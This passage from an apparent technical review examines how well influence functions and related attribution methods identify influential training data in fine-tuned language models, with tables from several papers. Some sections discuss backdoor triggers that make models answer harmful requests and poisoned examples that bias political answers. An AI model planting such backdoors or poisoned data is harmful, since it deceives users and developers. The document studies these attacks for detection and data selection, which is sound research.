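| Selection method | Llama 3.1, Alpaca-GPT4 | Llama 3.1, WizardLM | Mistral, Alpaca-GPT4 | Mistral, WizardLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUGGETS | 1.133 | 1.133 | 1.201 | 1.249 |
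| IFD | 1.198 | 1.186 | 1.248 | 1.294 |
| In-context influence | 1.215 | 1.169 | 1.261 | 1.308 |

In-context influence beat the full data in all four cases, but it was only slightly ahead of IFD in three and behind it in the fourth. The comparison had no random baseline, and IFD is an uncertain substitute for one. In Ivison and colleagues' tests, IFD had the best AlpacaEval score on the smaller pool but a lower average over all tasks than random selection. Beating IFD in a judge model's evaluation therefore doesn't show that a method beats random data more generally.

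The abstract also states that difficult examples tend to have low in-context influence, but Han and Huang's figures contradict this. The rank correlation between IFD and in-context influence was positive on both datasets (0.39 and 0.26), so difficult examples were not less influential overall. Difficulty is still a poor way to find the most influential examples, because the top 10% of examples under the two rankings overlapped by only 10% and 14%, about what one would expect by chance.

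Han and Huang did compare their method with random selection in a test on medical questions, using 30% of the data. In-context influence beat random selection on all three benchmarks for both models, sometimes by a wide margin. On the medical part of MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.3 with selected data, 45.7 with random data and 71.3 with the full dataset. A random 30% rarely does so much worse than the full dataset in the other experiments discussed here, so the random run may have gone unusually badly. More random draws and a score for the untuned model would help settle this.

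## Where and why influence estimates go wrong on large language models

An influence score can go wrong because it is a poor estimate of how an example changes the query loss, or because the query loss is a poor measure of the behaviour the developer cares about. The two problems need different remedies, but many experiments on large models can't show which one caused the error.

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) conclude that influence functions perform poorly in most settings, partly because of how they are defined. They fine-tuned chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA and compared three influence methods (DataInf, LiSSA and plain gradient dot products) with representation similarity, computed from the last token's hidden state.

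### Three tasks on Llama 2 and Mistral

The first task is to find harmful training data. Li and colleagues mixed 20 harmful examples with 20, 60 or 230 harmless ones, fine-tuned on the mixture, and used harmful responses as queries. With 20 of each, every method ranked a harmful example first for at least 82% of queries. The table shows the results with 230 harmless examples, when only 8% of the data was harmful.

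| Method | Llama 2: top example harmful | Llama 2: harmful examples found in top 20 | Mistral: top example harmful | Mistral: harmful examples found in top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.1% | 13.4% | 21.2% | 10.7% |
| LiSSA | 0.3% | 14.3% | 21.2% | 10.8% |
| DataInf | 7.3% | 13.6% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Representation similarity | 97.7% | 51.3% | 96.0% | 16.1% |

A random ranking would score 8% in every column. Representation similarity almost always ranks a harmful example first, but its top 20 leaves out about half of the harmful examples on Llama 2 and five-sixths on Mistral, so a developer could not rely on it to remove all the harmful data.

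The 0.1% on Llama 2 is far below chance, so random noise can't explain it. A few harmless examples probably ranked first for nearly every query, which can happen with dot products if those examples have large gradients. Cosine similarity would have removed that advantage, but Li and colleagues did not test it.

In the other tasks, the top examples should belong to the same class as the query. In three of them, the classes are five emotions, ten ways of editing a sentence, and ten types of maths problem. For backdoor attacks, which make a model answer harmful requests only when they contain a trigger phrase, the phrase defines the class. For a class of n examples, the table shows what share of them each method ranked in its top n on Llama 2.

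| Task | Dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 23.3% | 23.4% | 27.5% | 48.0% |
| Sentence editing | 12.6% | 12.9% | 24.4% | 98.3% |
| Maths problems | 85.1% | 85.1% | 85.2% | 100% |
| Backdoor, one trigger | 73.0% | 73.1% | 76.0% | 99.9% |
| Backdoor, five triggers | 24.8% | 24.9% | 26.9% | 91.3% |

The sentence-editing and maths tasks come from the DataInf paper, where dot products did well on sentence editing and badly on maths, the reverse of the pattern here. Results on the same tasks evidently depend a lot on the model and training settings, so neither paper's figures reliably predict how well the methods will work elsewhere.

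### Shared category is not measured influence

Li and colleagues counted a training example as correct if it belonged to the same category as the query. They did not measure each example's effect by retraining without it. The harmful examples clearly mattered as a group, because fine-tuning on the mixture of 250 examples raised the attack success rate on Llama 2 from 0.24% to 90.48%, while fine-tuning on harmless examples alone raised it only to 0.48%. But this doesn't show that each harmful example had more influence than every harmless one, because if 20 examples teach the model to comply, removing one may change little.

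Some apparent mistakes may be correct. DataInf ranked an answer about recycling paper highest for a harmful answer about insider trading. Both are numbered lists, so training on the recycling answer could well lower the loss on the harmful one. In the backdoor task, the published samples give almost the same answer to one request under several triggers. An example with a different trigger could therefore have a large influence on the query, but ranking it highly counts as an error in the test.

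The harmless examples were also easy to tell apart from the harmful ones by topic. In DATE-LM, representation similarity did much worse once the data included safe refusals. Filtering with LESS gave the safest retrained models, even though LESS was weaker at detecting harmful examples.

Li and colleagues did retrain models in one experiment, using a smaller training set that combined the top-ranked examples for each query. On emotions and sentence editing, models trained on sets chosen by influence performed worse than those trained on sets chosen by representation similarity. On maths, all methods gave similar results, close to those from the full data. This experiment is better evidence against using influence scores to select data. It doesn't test whether the scores predict the effect of removing one example, because keeping only a small subset is a much larger change.

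### Does damping make curvature irrelevant?

Li and colleagues' first explanation is that when the Hessian has low rank, meaning the loss curves in only a few directions, its damped inverse is close to the identity matrix divided by the damping $\lambda$. Influence functions would then be little more than gradient dot products.

This can be checked one direction at a time. In a direction with curvature $h$, the damped inverse multiplies a gradient by $1/(h+\lambda)$, while the proposed approximation multiplies it by $1/\lambda$. The gap is

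$$\frac{1}{\lambda} - \frac{1}{h+\lambda} = \frac{h}{\lambda(h+\lambda)}.$$

As a share of $1/\lambda$, the gap is $h/(h+\lambda)$. It is small only where $h$ is much smaller than $\lambda$.

| Curvature $h$, with $\lambda = 0.1$ | Damped inverse | Approximation | Gap as share of approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.90 | 10 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.099 | 10 | 99% |

A low-rank Hessian can still have large curvature. The proof expands the inverse as a series in $H/\lambda$, which converges only if every curvature is smaller than $\lambda$ in size. A Hessian with nonzero curvature in only one direction has rank one, but if that curvature, $h$, is 10, the approximation is about a hundred times too large in that direction.

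For the Gauss–Newton matrix and the usual language-model loss, flat directions have no effect on the scores of training examples. The matrix and the training gradients come from the same derivatives of the model's outputs, so every training gradient lies entirely in the curved directions. This is true even when the matrix has low rank and looks like the identity after damping because most of its directions are flat.

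Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 1), the training example's gradient is (3, −0.5), and the curvatures in the two directions are 10 and 0.01. The dot product is 2.5, so the example looks helpful. With damping of 0.1, the influence function gives $3/10.1 - 0.5/0.11 = -4.25$ (before dividing by the number of examples), so the example is misleading. Adding a million flat directions in which both gradients are zero would make the Hessian's rank tiny compared with its size, but wouldn't change either score.

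The choice of damping also matters. Li and colleagues state that they use the same damping as Grosse and colleagues, who set it to a tenth of a layer's average curvature. The curvature in at least one direction must therefore be at least ten times the damping. If only 1% of directions are curved, their average curvature is a thousand times the damping. Under this rule, a lower rank makes the approximation worse in the directions that matter.

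The experimental evidence for the explanation is also weak. Li and colleagues illustrate it with simulated random matrices and do not report the curvature of their fine-tuned models. LiSSA scored almost the same as dot products, but it ran for only ten steps, and stopping early has nearly the same effect as extra damping. DataInf often ranked the examples quite differently from dot products. On sentence editing with Llama 2, its top example was in the right class 39% of the time, compared with 14% for dot products. On Mistral with 25% harmful data, DataInf did much worse than dot products, at 7.5% compared with 35%.

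The curvature estimate changed the ranking, sometimes for the worse. Damping can still overwhelm curvature if a developer sets it too high, but to find out, the developer would need to compare the curvature $h$ with the damping $\lambda$ rather than count curved directions. *Better Hessians Matter* and other tests on smaller models found that curvature can improve the scores. *Steering by Influence* (2026) suggests that the correction helps partly by giving less weight to changes that disturb the model broadly and more to changes specific to one concept.

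### What influence functions compute in a neural network

The second explanation is that fine-tuning may not have converged, while the formula assumes that the model is at a minimum of its training loss. Li and colleagues found that the accuracy of influence scores was low and unstable across successive checkpoints, while representation similarity stayed accurate.

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) divided the difference between the influence estimate and the result of retraining without an example into five parts.

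1. Retraining starts from the original initial parameters, while an influence function describes a change near the trained ones. A network has many good solutions, so the two can end up in different places.
2. Damping keeps the parameters close to their trained values, which ordinary retraining doesn't do.
3. If training stopped early, further training changes the model even when nobody removes an example.
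4. The formula treats the response to removal as a straight line.
5. The solver finds only an approximate answer.

Bae and colleagues consider only the last two to be errors, because the others come from asking a different question. In their tests on networks ranging from small classifiers to a two-layer language model, these other sources accounted for most of the mismatch. For the language model, which they trained for ten epochs, early stopping contributed most.

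The different question is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which Grosse and colleagues later adopted. For trained parameters $\theta^s$ and an example $z$ with its weight reduced by $\varepsilon$, it is

$$\arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_i(\theta,\theta^s) - \varepsilon\,\ell(z;\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2.$$

The term $D_i$ measures how far the model's output on training example $i$ has moved from its trained value. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the minimum is exactly $\theta^s$ even if training stopped before the model converged, so the question still makes sense in that case.

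If the model with training examples 1, 2 and 9 stops training early, at $\theta = 3$, then removing the example 1 and training to the new minimum moves $\theta$ to 5.5, a shift of 2.5. But training longer on all three examples would have moved $\theta$ from 3 to 4 anyway, so 1 unit of that shift is not caused by removing the example. The PBRF with no damping gives a shift of 1. The influence function estimates 0.67, which is much closer to the PBRF's shift than to the 2.5 from further training.

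The next table shows a similar pattern for networks that classify handwritten digits. It gives the rank correlation between influence estimates and actual changes in test loss after removing a random training example.

| Network | Retraining from the start | Further training without the example | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
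| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Bae and colleagues removed only 20 examples per network, so the smaller correlations could easily be due to chance. Even so, the estimates match the PBRF far better than they match retraining from scratch, where all five correlations are close to zero.

This answers part of Li and colleagues' objection, because an influence function can describe a model that hasn't converged. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. The PBRF is less useful to a developer who will train a new model on the selected data, because it describes a small adjustment to the existing model. Removing more examples in these experiments also sharply increased the straight-line error and widened the gap between retraining from scratch and continuing from the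 trained parameters. Selecting 5% of a pool removes far more data than the experiments did.

More damping makes the solver and the linear approximation more accurate, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the estimate then describes a model whose parameters can hardly change. The PBRF also hasn't been tested on models as large as those Li and colleagues used, so it is unclear whether their scores approximated it well.

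### Equal distance, different direction

The third and most fundamental explanation is that influence functions estimate how an example changes the model's parameters, and Li and colleagues argue that such changes don't reliably reflect changes in behaviour. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 on harmless or harmful data, the parameters moved by the same distance, 0.13. Yet the harmful data raised the attack success rate by about 91 points, while the harmless data raised it by 0.24.

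Equal distance doesn't mean equal direction. The two fine-tuned models were 0.18 apart, so the cosine of the angle between their parameter changes is

$$\frac{0.13^2 + 0.13^2 - 0.18^2}{2 \times 0.13 \times 0.13} \approx 0.04.$$

The angle is about 88 degrees, so the changes were nearly perpendicular, though the angle is approximate because the distances varied by about 0.02. An influence function uses $\nabla\ell(q)^\top\Delta$, the part of the parameter change $\Delta$ that affects the query loss, and not the length of $\Delta$. Two changes of the same length can have very different effects on that loss.

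The overall angle isn't a good guide to behaviour either. By the same calculation, the changes from harmful and mixed data were about 83 degrees apart, although both models had attack success rates above 90%. Most of each change may be irrelevant to safety, and a small shared part may make the model comply. Li and colleagues are right that neither similar distances nor different parameters reveal much about behaviour, but this doesn't count against a score that measures one specific effect of the change.

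Exact influence is a more direct test of the definition. It also works entirely through changes in the parameters, so exact scores should fail too if the definition is at fault. But MAGIC's exact scores predicted the loss of retrained Gemma-2B models almost perfectly when 1% of the instruction data was removed. The failure of approximate scores must therefore come mainly from the approximations, at least when the removal is small and the random seed is fixed. MAGIC's test measured loss, however, so it doesn't show whether scores that predict loss accurately also predict behaviour well.

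### Fragility in deep networks

Doubts about influence functions predate large language models. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence estimates with the results of retraining, using image classifiers and a tiny network that identifies iris flowers. The iris network was small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian, so an inaccurate solver couldn't have caused the errors in its influence estimates.

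The iris estimates had a rank correlation of 0.97 with retraining when the model was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. The penalty adds curvature in every direction, which brings the loss closer to the bowl shape that the formula assumes. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too. The results were similar for handwritten digits. For the test image with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.87 with a small convolutional network and 0.22 with the much deeper ResNet-50.

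Not every result fits this pattern. On CIFAR-10, some networks had higher correlations without weight decay. Bae and colleagues studied the sources of error separately and found no strong effect of depth, and the error from the straight-line approximation shrank as networks got wider. The networks in both papers were small and trained from scratch, so the correlations don't transfer directly to LoRA fine-tuning of a pretrained model.

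The accuracy of influence estimates can also depend on an example's position in the ranking. On the small convolutional network, Basu and colleagues found that the estimates agreed well with retraining for the 100 training images with the highest scores, but much less well for 100 images around the 30th percentile. This is a reason to trust the top of a ranking more than a cut-off in the middle.

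On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15 between influence estimates and retraining results for both test images they tried. But the retraining results were themselves unreliable. Training the original model for two more epochs on all the images lowered the loss on one test image by 0.679, and removing a single training image is unlikely to have an effect that large. Bae and colleagues later described this early-stopping problem. Basu and colleagues suggest measuring the influence of groups of training examples instead of single ones.

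Deng and colleagues found that matching the influence score to the optimizer was useful for Llama 3.2-1B. Doing so also reduced the error for GPT-2. At a learning rate of 0.0001, it raised the rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects from 0.37 to 0.73.

Deng and colleagues also derive a way to estimate each score's remaining error without retraining. On two models that classify digits, these estimates had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors. A developer could use the estimates to ignore unreliable scores, although Deng and colleagues have not tested them on a language model.

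### Scores that change with the random seed

An influence score that is exact for one training run may still be wrong for another. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* tests this with a small network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. The table gives the average rank correlation between scores from two runs that differed only in the initial parameters, the order of the data or the batch size.

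| Score | Different initial parameters | Different data order | Different batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Influence function | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| TracIn with checkpoints | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The leave-one-out result matters most because it involves no approximation. An example's actual effect in one run barely predicts its effect in another. This is an extreme case, since the task is so easy that removing one of 1,000 images hardly matters and noise probably dominates. But a single example in a large instruction pool should also have a tiny effect, and Lee and colleagues found almost no agreement between exact scores from different language-model runs.

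Stable scores are not necessarily accurate. TracIn and the gradient similarities agree across runs partly because they ignore how a change at one training step affects later steps. In the same paper, plain gradient similarity was among the most stable methods but did poorly at detecting poisoned training data. The paper recommends averaging scores over several runs, which made them more stable. Averaged TracIn was the best at finding poisoned examples on both datasets tested.

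Averaging an example's influence over training runs can still hide differences that matter. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) describes two suspect examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point, but only in one run out of ten. The average gain is the same, but a developer who trains once would do better to remove the first, while one who trains many models and keeps the best would do better to remove the second.

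Panda and colleagues therefore define influence by how easily one can tell runs with an example from runs without it. If a test wrongly rejects "with" at a rate $\alpha$ and misses "without" at a rate $\beta$, the influence is

$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If $\alpha$ is 5% and $\beta$ is 36%, $\mu$ is about 2, as for two bell curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart. Measuring this directly would take many retrained models, so f-INE estimates it from checkpoints of one run.

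1. At each checkpoint, add the example to a random batch and measure how similar the batch's gradients are to the query's gradient.
2. Do the same for a random batch without the example.
3. Subtract the similarity measured on a second, auxiliary model, to reduce the correlation between checkpoints.
4. Compare the two sets of values at every possible threshold, calculate $\mu$ each time, and keep the value furthest from zero.

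Panda and colleagues tested f-INE on Llama-3.1-8B using LIMA, a set of about 1,000 instruction examples, plus 50 added examples biased against Joe Biden or against abortion. The added examples raised the share of negative answers by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion. For Biden, the top 20% of the f-INE ranking contained more than 60% of the poisoned examples, compared with 44% for LESS. This improvement is useful, but only about one in seven of the examples f-INE flagged was poisoned, and the researchers didn't retrain the model without the flagged examples.

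Over three seeds, f-INE scores varied 64% less than LESS scores relative to their average size. This may overstate the gain in stability, because LESS averages cosines that can be close to zero, and dividing by an average near zero inflates the relative variation. f-INE keeps the most extreme $\mu$, which pushes its scores away from zero. Comparing how much the rankings varied would have been fairer.

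One of f-INE's successes is also hard to reconcile with its theory. Panda and colleagues argue that a single $\mu$ is enough because the combined effect of many training steps approaches a bell curve. But f-INE found one subtly biased story about Biden's childhood because a few checkpoints had unusually high similarities, although the averages with and without the story were close. A bell curve wouldn't have such a long tail. Taking the most extreme value may be a good way to detect rare effects, but it can also pick up chance outliers.

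### Loss as a poor stand-in for behaviour

Even accurate, stable influence scores can misrank training examples by their effect on a behaviour, because the query loss averages over every token of a response, while the behaviour may depend on only a few. Suppose a harmful response has 100 tokens and the first one determines whether the model complies. One training example raises that token's probability from 1% to 60%, which lowers the token's loss by 4.1 and the average loss by 0.041. Another example only teaches the model to write numbered lists, which lowers the loss on each of the other 99 tokens by 0.05 and the average loss by 0.050. The second example gets the higher score even though it doesn't make the model more likely to comply.

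This could explain why an answer about recycling ranked first for a question about insider trading. It also fits Nayak and colleagues' finding that gradient distances predict query loss much better than they predict task scores.

Contrasting two responses can help. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by their influence on a correct sentence minus their influence on an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". What the two sentences share largely cancels out. The contrast was essential for reflexive pronouns and for words like "anymore", which normally need a negative, but ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for phrases such as "there are few", the word order of questions, and facts.

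Sindlinger and colleagues also cite Kowal and colleagues (2026), who found that influence on the loss tends to identify examples related to general concepts in the query rather than to the specific trait. Measuring influence on a representation of the trait worked better.

For safety, the natural contrast is between complying and refusing. GradShield uses this contrast when it compares "I" with "Sure", and IF-Guide similarly subtracts the gradients of non-toxic text. But the developer has to know what the alternative response should be, which is easy for refusals and harder for something like a good essay, where the better and worse versions differ in many ways.

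### Rewording the query set

Gradients also depend on wording. Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, wrote five versions of each query set that had the same content but differed slightly in wording or formatting. They used each version to select 5% of a pool, then measured the overlap between two selections as the number of examples in both divided by the number in either. The table compares LESS with their method, CIGA.

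| Task | LESS, Llama 2 7B | CIGA, Llama 2 7B | LESS, Qwen3 4B | CIGA, Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDiQA | 41.4% | 42.4% | 62.8% | 50.0% |
| MMLU | 62.2% | 76.0% | 57.0% | 68.1% |
| BBH | 68.9% | 71.9% | 48.6% | 67.1% |
| GSM8K | 46.1% | 52.0% | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| HellaSwag | 22.6% | 49.3% | 18.5% | 36.6% |

Two random selections would overlap by about 2.6%, so LESS is far from random. But with an overlap of 13.3%, two selections share less than a quarter of their examples. On GSM8K with Qwen3, a developer who reworded the questions would end up with a mostly different training set.

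Rewording a query changes its loss, and different examples may lower the new loss most. Exact influence scores would probably change too, so a change in the estimates isn't necessarily an error. A developer can choose the method as well as the wording, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick the method that supports the claim they want to make about the data.

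CIGA is designed to make the selection depend less on wording. It measures the updates for all five versions of each query and chooses a layer where they are large but differ little between versions. This layer was always near the middle of the model, such as layers 12 to 16 of the 32 in Llama 2. CIGA ranks the pool by gradient similarity in that layer and combines this ranking with one from a sentence encoder. Most of the improvement in overlap comes from the choice of layer. Without the sentence encoder, the average overlap on Llama 2 is 56.4%, compared with 58.3% for the full method and 48.2% for LESS.

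CIGA isn't always more stable than LESS. On TyDiQA with Qwen3, the overlap was 50.0% with CIGA and 62.8% with LESS. Models trained on CIGA's selections beat random selection by an average of 2.1 points for Llama 2 and 1.0 for Qwen3, compared with 0.7 and 0.6 for LESS. Gu and colleagues also report that CIGA took 21 GPU-hours instead of 74, because it uses one checkpoint and one layer.

Stability alone doesn't explain the better scores. LESS's selections overlapped most across versions of the queries on BBH with Llama 2, at 68.9%, but the model trained on them scored 40.0, nearly two points below random selection. A developer can reword the queries to find fragile selections without training a model, but still has to train one to find out whether a stable selection is any good.
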